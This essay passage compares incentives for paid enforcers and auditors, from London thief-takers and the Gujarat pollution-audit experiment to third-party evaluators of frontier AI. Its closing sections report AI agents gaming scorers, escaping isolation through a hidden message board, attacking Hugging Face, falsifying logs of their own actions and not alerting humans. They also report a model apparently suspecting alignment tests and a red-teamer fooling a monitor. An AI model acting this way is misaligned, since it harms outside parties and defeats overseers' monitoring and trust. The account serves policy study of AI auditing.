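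The dates fit badly, however. The new police came seventy-five years after the McDaniel scandal. A long delay does not rule out a cause, especially when many people opposed having any police at all, but Parliament had already responded to the abuses by abolishing conviction rewards eleven years before the force existed. If Gash is right that nobody in an official position proposed radical reform of the police until 1828, then evidence of corrupt officers had not persuaded the committees that sat from 1816 onwards to propose it.

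In the Act's preamble, Parliament complained that property crime had increased and that the night watch could not cope. It said that watchmen were often unfit for the work, were too few, had no authority outside their local boundaries, and did not cooperate with each other. It did not mention thief-takers, rewards or perjury. Parliament may have had motives it did not state, but it had no obvious reason to hide a concern about thief-takers, since few people would have defended them.

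The arrangements Parliament left in place are stronger evidence. The Bow Street runners, the thief-takers' closest successors, worked for another ten years. The *London Review of Books* attributes their disbandment to a reorganisation in which magistrates lost their executive powers, which left the runners without a place in the system. Radzinowicz finds that there were still remarkably few limits on the rewards a policeman could accept after 1829. Peel wrote in October 1829 that he was "very far from being prepared to admit" that higher salaries would make the force more efficient. If he had believed that private money had corrupted the police, he would probably have wanted to pay them enough to do without it.

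The abuses therefore explain the end of conviction rewards much better than they explain the creation of the Metropolitan Police. They may still have contributed indirectly, because once the state stopped paying for convictions, it needed another way to get robbers caught, and a salaried force was one. This link is a guess, and the new force was a poor substitute for detectives because its main job was patrol.

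### The watch, the riots and the Home Secretary

In 1829 Parliament was replacing the night watchmen, if anybody, and they had been turning into a salaried force for almost a century. London Lives traces the change to 1735, when two rich Westminster parishes obtained Acts that let them tax residents and hire watchmen directly. Nearly every parish in the capital had such an Act by 1800. From 1774 Parliament set minimum numbers, pay and duties for the watch in Westminster, and in 1785 the City created a patrol in blue coats and hats, armed with staffs and cutlasses.

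By 1829 Londoners were used to paying a local tax for uniformed men to walk the streets at night, but they had no single force. One ward of the City had a constable for every 28 houses, while another district had one for every 267. A thief who crossed a parish boundary might leave behind the only watchman looking for him. Parliament complained of these faults in the preamble, and they had little to do with how anyone was paid. The history of the watch explains the form of the new police well, but it explains the timing less well, since London had been divided among parishes throughout the century.

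Colquhoun supplied the argument for prevention. He pointed out that many victims of small robberies accepted the loss to avoid the trouble and expense of a prosecution, and that this encouraged thieves. In 1798 he helped to establish a Marine Police Office to stop theft in the port of London. Merchants in the West India trade, whose complaint was pilfering rather than corrupt thief-takers, paid for it at first, and the government took over the funding two years later.

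The argument for prevention was partly an argument against rewards. A man who is paid for convictions earns nothing from a robbery that never takes place. Anyone who accepted Henry Grey Bennet's charge that officers left young thieves alone until convicting them would bring a £40 reward had a reason to want policemen whose pay did not depend on crime. This is probably the best link between the thief-takers and the new police of 1829, though it concerns the crimes thief-takers had no reason to prevent and not the innocent men they framed.

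Fear of disorder is another common explanation. During the Gordon Riots of 1780, crowds burned down the Bow Street office along with John Fielding's record books, and the City formed its patrol partly in response. But Peel's bill passed forty-nine years after the riots. That delay should count against the riots as a cause if the seventy-five-year delay counts against the McDaniel scandal.

The fear of revolution fits the later Acts better. Koyama follows historians who think the rural gentry accepted police in the 1830s because they had begun to fear an uprising. Until then, many of them had worried more about outsiders policing their districts and about the government gaining jobs to hand out to its supporters. He concludes that the rapid spread of police across the country was not a direct response to the failings of the old system.

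Opposition of this kind had held back reform for decades. Many people in eighteenth-century England saw a paid, professional police as a step towards tyranny, and Friedman adds that they also disliked the idea because it was French. Peel got round some of the opposition by having a committee make the case first and by leaving out the City, whose rulers wanted to protect their own police. Even so, Gash reports that some parishes obstructed the new force and that London crowds were hostile to it.

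Laverick and Joyce studied parliamentary committee reports from 1798 to 1828 and conclude that the case for reform rested on how London's policing was structured, organised and governed. That seems about right for 1829. The watch was paid but fragmented, people thought property crime was rising, and Peel, a determined Home Secretary, had the votes. Corrupt thief-takers had made the old arrangements harder to defend, but Peel would probably have had a good enough case without them.

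### Friedman's defence of private prosecution

Reformers might have been wrong to think the old system was failing. Friedman calls it a puzzle that private prosecution worked at all, since victims had so little to gain from it. His answers are that victims could make a deal with the thief and could join together to deter theft.

He argues that compounding a felony, a private deal between victim and thief, left both sides better off than a trial. If, to use invented figures, a trial would cost the victim £10 and the thief's family could raise £20 to save him from the gallows, any payment up to £20 might suit both sides. On this view, a case reached a jury only when bargaining had failed.

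However, the thief could refuse to pay, and a victim who would lose £10 by going to court might well give up. The law gave the victim some reason to prosecute, because he could forfeit the money he had pledged if he failed to appear. But only two of the 28 prosecutors in the Essex study who brought no indictment lost their pledges.

Friedman also argues that this system produced more honest evidence than a civil suit, where the victim collects damages if he wins. A victim who gained nothing from a conviction had little reason to lie to the jury. He might threaten to lie unless he was paid, but the threat would not be very believable, because carrying it out would earn him nothing.

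This argument works for an ordinary victim who appears in court once, but much less well for somebody like Wild, who had reason to carry out a threat because other thieves would hear of it and pay. It does not cover conviction rewards at all, because a £40 reward gave witnesses the reason to lie that Friedman says private prosecution lacked. He is defending private prosecution without the state's money, and the thief-takers are not much evidence against that.

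He has some evidence that the system worked fairly well. By 1802, the rate of homicide indictments in urban Surrey had fallen almost to 0.8 per 100,000 people a year, the rate of homicides known to police across England in 1906–10. If the two rates are even roughly comparable, most of the long fall in killing happened before the police were created.

### Associations for the prosecution of felons

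A shopkeeper would like thieves to believe that he always prosecutes, but they know he can save money by letting a caught thief go. From the middle of the eighteenth century, many property owners dealt with this problem by joining an association for the prosecution of felons. Koyama has found the names of 534 associations, and estimates run as high as 4,000 between 1750 and 1850.

Neighbours, usually living within a few miles of each other, paid into a common fund. When a thief robbed one of them, the association advertised a reward, helped to pay for the prosecution and sometimes provided a solicitor. Many associations printed their members' names in the local newspaper. Friedman thinks the main purpose was to commit members to prosecuting, since a member who had already paid for the prosecution had less reason to back out, and thieves could read who the members were.

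Koyama qualifies this, noting that associations often paid only part of the cost and so also relied on rules and social pressure. The Tanworth association of 1784 expelled any member who made a deal with a thief, and required a member who refused to give evidence to repay whatever the treasurer had spent on his case. Many associations fined members who missed the general meeting, and some used subscriptions to help pay for the annual dinner. Some charged by the amount of property protected. At Hemsworth in Yorkshire, a member with more than 100 acres paid at least a guinea, and a smaller landholder at least half that.

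The costs were considerable. A Staffordshire association advertised in 1790 that it had spent £230 on prosecutions in four years and won six convictions, four of which ended in hangings. That is about £38 a conviction, close to the £40 reward the state was paying for convicting a robber.

The associations also offered rewards for convictions, typically five to ten guineas for a robbery. In 1832 a farmer at Stoke Golding and his association each offered five guineas for evidence that convicted whoever had stolen his horse, and promised to seek a pardon for any accomplice who informed. Private people were still paying for convictions fourteen years after Parliament had stopped. Five guineas was 57 days' summer wages for a farm labourer, enough to tempt somebody to lie. Koyama reports no frauds like McDaniel's among the associations, but he was studying how they raised and spent money, not whether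 the people they convicted were guilty. A gang would at least have struggled to live on small rewards scattered across the countryside.

An association might protect its members by sending thieves to rob their neighbours. Friedman works through this in an appendix, and the answer depends on how easily thieves could be replaced:

- If many people would take up theft as soon as it paid better than honest work, protecting some houses does not endanger the others. There are fewer good targets, so some thieves leave the trade, and the rest go on robbing the same kinds of places as before.
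- If thieves are few and have no good alternative, they stay in the trade and turn to houses they would once have ignored. Non-members then suffer more theft. But a thief who is hanged or transported is also harder to replace, which protects everyone.

In the second case, the overall effect could be positive or negative. Koyama doubts that much theft shifted to non-members nearby, because a thief would have had to know who the members were and whose property he was stealing. He also thinks that anyone who did suffer could join, but while a farmer might have been able to afford half a guinea a year, his labourers could not.

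The system most clearly failed poor victims. One of the cheaper prosecutions Koyama describes, in 1829, cost £6 6s. 8d. A farm labourer earning 22d. a day in summer would have had to work 69 days to pay for it. The historian David Philips found more than twenty associations that offered to prosecute for poor non-members, but there is little sign that they often did so. In one case the North Elmham association spent £12 13s. 2d. convicting a man who had stolen two donkeys from two poor parishioners. Such help was at the committee's discretion. Friedman suggests that associations seldom helped outsiders because they thought another thief would soon replace the one they convicted, but they may have been saving their money for members.

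Patrols were harder to fund than prosecutions because everybody on a road benefited, whether or not they had subscribed. The association at Barnet, north of London, did fund patrols, and by the 1820s its men covered a circuit of eight or nine miles. Its prosecutions fell from 22 in the first year to two by 1828. Its secretary took this as proof of success, but members of Parliament asked him whether he had merely driven the thieves into the next parish.

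Hammersmith tried the same thing and failed. Its association had 183 members and raised almost £99 at the start, enough to begin a watch of fifteen men. Members then stopped paying regularly, particularly once robberies had fallen. The association cut the watch to eight men by 1815 and dissolved in 1818. A successor lasted a year, and a last attempt failed in 1824. A compulsory rate like the one Parliament imposed in 1829 solved this problem because nobody could benefit from the patrol and refuse to pay for it.

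Most associations faded away after the police arrived. The one at Clapham disappeared within a year, though some rural ones worked alongside the police for decades, and a few survived into the twentieth century as dining clubs. People who had to pay for the police through their rates had little reason to pay for an association as well, so the decline does not show that the associations had done the job badly.

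### Corruption on a salary

The new police were slow to develop detectives, and after several botched investigations the Home Office set up a detective department of just eight men in the early 1840s. The police also had more power over poor people's daily lives than the associations had wanted. Koyama notes that associations left gambling and disorderly behaviour alone, while the police of the 1830s and 1840s tried to suppress such habits among the working class.

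Officers also received money beyond their wages. Parliament included the heading "Rewards for activity" in the section on pay, and the Police Gazette continued to advertise rewards from the public. A policeman could still claim 20 shillings for catching an army deserter, or a share of the fine when he caught somebody evading customs or excise duties. According to Radzinowicz, the Commissioners had tightened the rules on these shares by 1855. An officer needed their permission to apply for a share, and they had to approve the payment and know which constables would receive it.

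Officers could also receive a bonus after a successful case. Binny's *Letter to the commissioner*, written on the Home Secretary's behalf in 1865, granted nine officers a total of £94 for detecting Franz Müller, who had been hanged for murdering a man on a London train. The largest payment was £20, to an inspector, and two constables got £2 each. This looks rather like a conviction reward, but nobody had a legal right to it, and a superior who knew the case had to recommend it. An officer who bent his evidence in the hope of a bonus was therefore less sure of being paid than a thief-taker, who knew before the trial that a guilty verdict would bring £40.

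Salaries did less to stop bribery. In 1877 four senior Scotland Yard detectives and a solicitor stood trial at the Old Bailey for conspiring to pervert the course of justice. Two swindlers, Harry Benson and William Kurr, had run a betting fraud and paid detectives to warn them when the police were getting close. The jury convicted three of the detectives, John Meiklejohn, Nathaniel Druscovich and William Palmer, along with the solicitor, and each received two years' hard labour. The jury acquitted the fourth detective, George Clarke.

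These detectives sold protection from arrest, as Wild had. A fixed salary removes the profit from convicting an innocent man, but a criminal can still offer a detective more than his salary. In one respect a salaried detective may be cheaper to bribe than a thief-taker, because he gives up no reward when he lets a man go. He risks losing his job and pension and going to prison, but those risks matter only if somebody is likely to find out. The scheme came out largely because Benson and Kurr, once in prison, informed on the detectives they had paid. The detectives' superiors had not discovered it themselves. The following year the government reorganised the detective branch as the Criminal Investigation Department.

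## The Gujarat experiment on auditors paid by the firms they audit

The swindlers Benson and Kurr had to pay Scotland Yard detectives in secret. In many modern industries, a company openly chooses and pays the firm that inspects it, and an AI company would do the same under a developer-pays audit. The English cases are little help in judging this arrangement because nobody counted the missed violations.

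*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat with the private auditors who check factories for pollution. The researchers changed who chose and paid some of the auditors, then had other people repeat the auditors' measurements.

### Audits that cost less than the measurements

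The High Court of Gujarat introduced private audits in 1996 because state inspectors did not seem to be enforcing pollution limits. Every year, a plant that might pollute heavily had to hire a certified audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons and sampled the wastewater and chimney gases. They then reported to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

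The court included some safeguards. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false readings. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running.

But the plant still chose its auditor, and auditors competed on price. A plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), and the average price was about 24,000. Properly auditing a textile mill, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors cannot have been taking all the samples. Before the experiment, regulators, auditors and plants agreed that the reports were unreliable, and the regulator gave them little more than a formal review.

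### What the researchers changed

The study covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund that the researchers had raised. This covered the cost of the measurements and a modest profit.
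3. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this might happen but not when.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The accuracy bonus, unlike a conviction reward, depended on whether an auditor's readings matched a second measurement, so the auditor had nothing to gain from making a clean plant look dirty.

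Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors did not know about these visits, and the regulator never saw the results.

### What the auditors reported

The table compares the auditors' readings with the colleges' repeat readings. The figures in the first three rows are approximate because they come from the researchers' statistical model. The last two rows show the share of airborne-particle readings that fell just under the legal limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it.

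| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the limit, all pollutants | 85% | 67% |
| Repeat readings within the limit, all pollutants | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |
| Auditors' particle readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particle readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80 per cent.

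Auditors under the old system seem to have invented many of their numbers. The colleges found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. If the auditors had only lowered the high readings, they would still have reported the very low ones at the cleanest plants. A figure just under the limit was convenient to invent because it passed the plant without drawing attention.

Some of this continued under the new system, since auditors still reported far too many particle readings just below the limit. They were too lenient on average, so the stricter system does not seem to have replaced missed violations with false reports of violations.

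The result does not depend on honest firms having joined the new system. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that a firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the researchers had assigned it than when the plant had hired it.

### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, surveyors measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the research network all four researchers belong to, puts the fall at 28 per cent.

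Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. This makes sense because an honest audit posed little risk to a moderately dirty plant. When a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 per cent.

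The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the change in reporting. The estimate depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old audit system, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings cuts it almost in half. The researchers think those readings are genuine, because the plants had polluted heavily before.

The researchers tentatively estimate that, per plant, the reform cost $1,300 and brought $7,300 in benefits, though these figures rest on strong assumptions about how much harm pollution does.

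### Which change mattered

The experiment shows that the package worked but not how much each part contributed, because the researchers introduced the first three changes together and had too few plants to test them one at a time.

The researchers argue that each part of the reform depended on the others. An auditor who received a higher fee without any checks could pocket the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. Checks would be weak if the plant could still hire an auditor known to be lenient. Random assignment would do little good if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples. This argument is plausible, but the experiment did not establish it.

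The accuracy bonus began a year later, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at the new-system plants had been falling, but it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus started, with no similar jump at the other plants. The bonus probably made the auditors more truthful. However, the researchers also randomly allocated auditors again at the start of that year, and more audit firms took part, so the bonus was not the only change.

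The repeat measurements may also have helped on their own. After a college rechecked a plant under the old system, the firm that had audited it reported more accurately at old-system plants, even though those plants still paid it. The researchers call this evidence tentative. If it holds up, random checks could make audits somewhat more accurate even where companies still choose their auditors.

Gujarat later adopted much of the package. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, the regulator in 2012 approved random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors, and put them into force in January 2015. 3ie does not list the accuracy bonus among the changes. J-PAL adds that software now assigns the auditors and that plants pay the fixed fee.

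In the experiment, plants neither chose nor paid their auditors. Under the statewide scheme they pay again, but they still cannot choose the auditor or bargain over the fee. That may be enough to keep auditors honest, since a plant that cannot dismiss its auditor has less leverage over him. But the experiment did not test this version, and J-PAL gives no figures on how accurate the audits have been since 2015.

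### Competition among inspectors

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that competition between auditors can make their work worse. The study covered 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 garages in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state licensed the garages and fixed the price of a test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, but drivers could choose which garage to use.

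The test fee mattered much less to a garage than the repair work a loyal customer might bring. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost more than $2,200 a year, and about half of a typical repair bill was gross profit. A driver whose car failed was 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage for the next year's test.

Bennett and colleagues compared garages with different numbers of rivals within a fifth of a mile, allowing for each car's model, age and mileage. Each additional rival raised the chance of a pass by 0.09 percentage points. Garages failed about 7 per cent of cars, so one more rival turned roughly one failure in 80 into a pass. The first rival had about three times that effect.

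This is a small effect, and nobody retested the cars, so the researchers had to infer that garages were cheating. Perhaps garages in busy areas simply saw cars in better condition. Three other findings make that less likely:

- Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of city governments and universities, did not pass more cars when they had more neighbours. They had no customers to lose.
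- Rivals made a difference for cars built before 2001 but almost none for newer ones. A mechanic could make a faulty car pass by clearing its stored fault codes, and the rules made this much easier with the older cars.
- New garages, which most needed customers, responded to rivals more strongly than established ones.

New York's fixed price did not keep garages honest, because customers could still take their business elsewhere. This supports Duflo and colleagues' argument that a fixed fee is not enough while the client chooses the auditor. The state also carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of garages in 2010 and revoked 66 licences.

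Credit ratings depend more on judgement than emissions tests do, so they are a closer comparison for AI audits. Bennett and colleagues cite a study by Becker and Milbourn, who found that bond ratings rose after a third rating agency entered the market.

Reputation can counteract these problems. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors were paid more even in Gujarat, and they think reputation should matter more in markets with only a few auditors. But they say recent American history suggests that reputation is not enough without a regulator.

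Carbon offsets, which companies buy to compensate for their own emissions, raise the same problem. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) describes a study by Coglianese and Giles of 95 projects that earlier research had found to exaggerate their benefits. Of the approved auditors still active in 2024, 64 per cent had validated at least one of these projects. This suggests that the problem went beyond a few rogue firms, but it is weak evidence of how often auditors were wrong, because an auditor who handled many projects could easily have approved one bad one. Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025) quotes the two researchers as blaming "unconscious bias" as well as money. If they are right, punishing deliberate fraud would not solve the whole problem.

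### Public and private auditors in nine industries

None of these studies compared private auditors with government ones. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) examined who designed the audits, who collected the evidence and who judged it in nine fields. Eight were American: aircraft safety, medical software, company accounts, securities, radio devices, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth was the European Union's oversight of large online platforms.

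Public bodies were more involved where an accident could badly hurt outsiders, where the risks were poorly understood, where checking a company's claims was expensive, and where the auditor had to see sensitive information. They were also more involved in industries with only a few large companies, perhaps because there were few enough audits for a public body to keep up with. For nuclear cybersecurity and aircraft, regulators took part in setting standards, collecting evidence, and judging it. For radio devices and company accounts, they mostly set standards and left the other two steps to private firms.

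Stein and colleagues recommend dividing the work on advanced AI along similar lines. Public bodies, or experts they appoint, should take part directly in tests for critical risks when those tests require sensitive information or access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public oversight could examine a company's management and most of its security, and run standard tests that require only an ordinary user's access. Stein and colleagues estimate that a country like the United States might need hundreds of public staff for this.

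The method Stein and colleagues used can support only part of this. They recorded how each industry divides the work but did not measure how well the audits performed, and they assume that an arrangement works if it suits the industry's conditions. That assumption is risky. Private firms do most of the auditing of company accounts, yet they mention that auditors withheld information in the scandal at Enron, an American energy company. Some arrangements may also have come about for political or historical reasons.

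Their measurements are rough, too. They judged how uncertain an industry's risks were partly by counting the pages in its technical standards. On their three-point scale of conditions that might call for public auditing, nuclear cybersecurity scored 2.66, aviation 2.43 and accounting 1.43. Advanced AI could score anywhere from 1.7, a little above accounting, to 2.86, higher than any of the nine. The case for public auditors therefore depends mainly on how dangerous one already thinks AI is. The staffing estimate is just as rough, since one of the figures behind it comes from scaling up a nuclear cybersecurity staff of about 40 in proportion to industry revenue.

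### What may not carry over to AI

The pressure on auditors to be lenient probably carries over to AI auditing, because it came from the client's power to choose its auditor and had little to do with pollution, but Gujarat's remedy would be harder to copy.

The researchers could identify a false reading because everybody agreed on what a correct one was. The limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and auditors and colleges used the same methods to measure it. Many AI risks have no agreed measure. If one auditor finds that a model will not help with a cyberattack, and a second gets it to help after a month of trying, the first may have been lenient, or may have had less skill or time. If auditors were paid a bonus for matching the second result, the first auditor could also lose the bonus for correctly reporting a danger that the second one missed.

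Repeating AI auditors' work would also cost far more. Collecting and analysing a year's samples from one plant in Gujarat cost about 20,000 rupees, or $400. Stein and colleagues asked 11 people with experience of AI auditing how much work different tests would need over the next few years if the risks proved serious. The respondents estimated that running a standard set of automated questions would take one to three people working for a week, while having experts try to draw out a model's dangerous abilities would take 10 to 100 people working for a month. Rechecking a random fifth of the automated tests would be easy, but rechecking a fifth of the expert tests would be a major expense.

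Random assignment suits a market with many similar clients and many interchangeable auditors. In its first year, the Gujarat study had 42 audit firms and hundreds of plants, most of them textile mills. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and an auditor needs time to understand each one's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor has to learn a client's business, but that would also give a developer longer to win the auditor over. An auditor who still needed the developer's goodwill for access would also have a reason to please it, even if someone else had made the assignment.

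Accurate audits would also need penalties behind them. In Gujarat, only the plants that could expect severe punishment cleaned up.

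## Private AI evaluators at work today

Frontier AI developers mostly let outsiders test their models by choice, on terms that each developer negotiates, whereas a factory in Gujarat had to let its auditor in. The testers include non-profits, companies and two government bodies: the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department.

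### Who tests the models and who pays

METR is a non-profit that studies whether developers are likely to lose control of their AI agents, systems that carry out long computer tasks by themselves. It is funded by donations, some of them from UK AISI, and earns a little from advising the European Union's AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and no longer accepts donations from frontier developers' employees. Its founder, Barnes, listed those donations among METR's conflicting incentives in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*. AI companies still give METR a lot of free access to their models.

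Apollo Research tests models for scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own. In July 2026 it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a market price, which makes its work the closest of these to a developer-pays audit. Under Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), its pay cannot depend on what it finds, it takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and staff with a financial interest in a developer do not take part in evaluating it.

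In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It raised money from investors and set up a team to build software for monitoring AI agents (Apollo Research, 2026). It wants its first customers to be companies at the forefront of building or using agents, so it could sell software to a developer whose models it tests. The New York garages that both tested and repaired cars had a similar conflict. Apollo's published rules cover grants and investments but do not mention product sales. Apollo has reserved one board seat for an independent director who is allowed to put its mission ahead of profit, and will later reserve a second.

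UK AISI and CAISI are publicly funded. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* argues that outside evaluators can be more credible because they have no conflict of interest, including when they choose which risks to test. A government tester has no customers to lose, but it still needs a developer's cooperation to get access to a model before release.

### What the testers can see and publish

In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that its first work for developers, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, should not be considered an audit. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and had no right to tell outsiders what it found.

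Access has improved since then. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), METR and Apollo have been able to read its models' reasoning traces, the records of their intermediate thinking, since GPT-5. Apollo used them to test whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly, and a tester who saw only the answers would have had no reason to doubt them. But in 52 per cent of the samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none of the comparison samples.

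A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI agent, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort, but the software would have caught the plan almost immediately if it had also checked the researcher's notes.

The widest assessment so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop.

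The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR calls an improvement on some earlier agreements. But until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could have withdrawn without METR telling the public. Companies could also remove that information from the report, and METR flagged a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

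### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Hundreds of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let METR investigate, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms:

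- OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why, one of which OpenAI had asked to add.
- METR could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. It also could not examine how the behaviour arose in training.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR could describe the terms of the engagement and say whether it thought anything important was missing.
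- METR took no fee. It used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data. They also could not run the main model involved, an unreleased one that OpenAI had shut down after the incident.

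On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 280 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and a large file of messages the agents had sent each other. METR asked for more data but offered to go ahead without it if METR could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted, saying that collecting everything would take much longer.

METR then tested how complete the transcripts were by picking messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. It found the agents behind only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that METR had transcripts of about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. OpenAI then collected a fuller set and invited METR back. With about 1,300 transcripts, METR could trace 99 of 100 sampled messages to agents in the set.

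The extra data changed the findings. METR learned only on its third visit that some agents had falsified the records of their own actions. If OpenAI had not invited METR back, the report would have warned readers that the data was incomplete, but it would not have mentioned the falsified records.

METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to isolate from one another, had built a message board inside a shared software store. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer, and they seem to have joined the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but METR found none that warned a human. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had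 made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another, though the cases METR saw were all small tests of the trick.

The terms did not prevent METR from publishing these findings, which embarrassed OpenAI. But OpenAI had already disclosed the break-in, and METR had agreed not to judge the questions most relevant to the company's responsibility. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. METR could report this, but its investigation did not cover whether OpenAI should have acted on it before July.

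METR also depended on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the analysis, because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. Copies of the same model made up about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which may have made the agents look better than they were. METR caught several errors but no lies, and said it might not have detected a lie.

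OpenAI commented on several drafts of METR's report. The private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI limited the public version to thirty direct quotations. METR says that, apart from the cuts it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions, but admits that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents affected its judgement calls in drafting the report.

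METR had no power to compel OpenAI to hand over a document, make an employee available or allow another day on site. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the *Brief independent investigation* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes, and suggested that legislation should require it after serious incidents if companies would not grant it voluntarily. Before this investigation began, METR had called on companies to log such incidents and, ideally, let independent researchers investigate the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

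Apollo Research argued in September that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside developers with the same access as employees. They would see much more, but they would also spend every day with the people they were judging, and the developer could still end the arrangement unless a law or contract prevented it.

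### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues would call little of this an audit in the full sense, which requires deep access to a developer's confidential information. They grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust:

1. At AI Assurance Level 1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system. This is the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI.
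2. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. They recommend this as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
3. At level 3, the auditor takes still less for granted and examines more of the company. Nobody can yet do this, for technical and organisational reasons.
4. At level 4, which is also out of reach for now, the auditor can rule out that the company has deceived it about anything that matters.

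METR's work at OpenAI does not fit neatly into one level, because it examined a single incident in depth rather than assessing the company. It clearly fell short of level 4. METR saw no sign that anyone had censored the transcripts, but it had to take OpenAI's word that nobody had.

Brundage and colleagues also object to the contracts behind current assessments. Each is a separate deal, the public rarely sees the terms, and the developer can influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluator publishes. A reader therefore cannot tell whether somebody softened or withheld a bad result. Even an accurate result can go out of date within days because developers keep changing their models.

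Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, to stop developers shopping around for a lenient auditor, and compulsory disclosure of financial ties. People would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers. A developer could correct factual errors in a report, but the auditor would choose how to measure safety. A new body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees the firms that audit American public companies. Brundage and colleagues also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for checks on audit quality, the nearest equivalent in their proposal to Gujarat's repeat measurements.

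The paper is less definite about who should pay the auditors. It says only that people should urgently explore ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. Staff of METR, Apollo and UL Solutions, a product-testing company, are among its co-authors, and their employers could gain work or influence if audits became common. That is a reason to read the proposals carefully, although the co-authors know better than most where current access falls short.

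### New York's audits of hiring software

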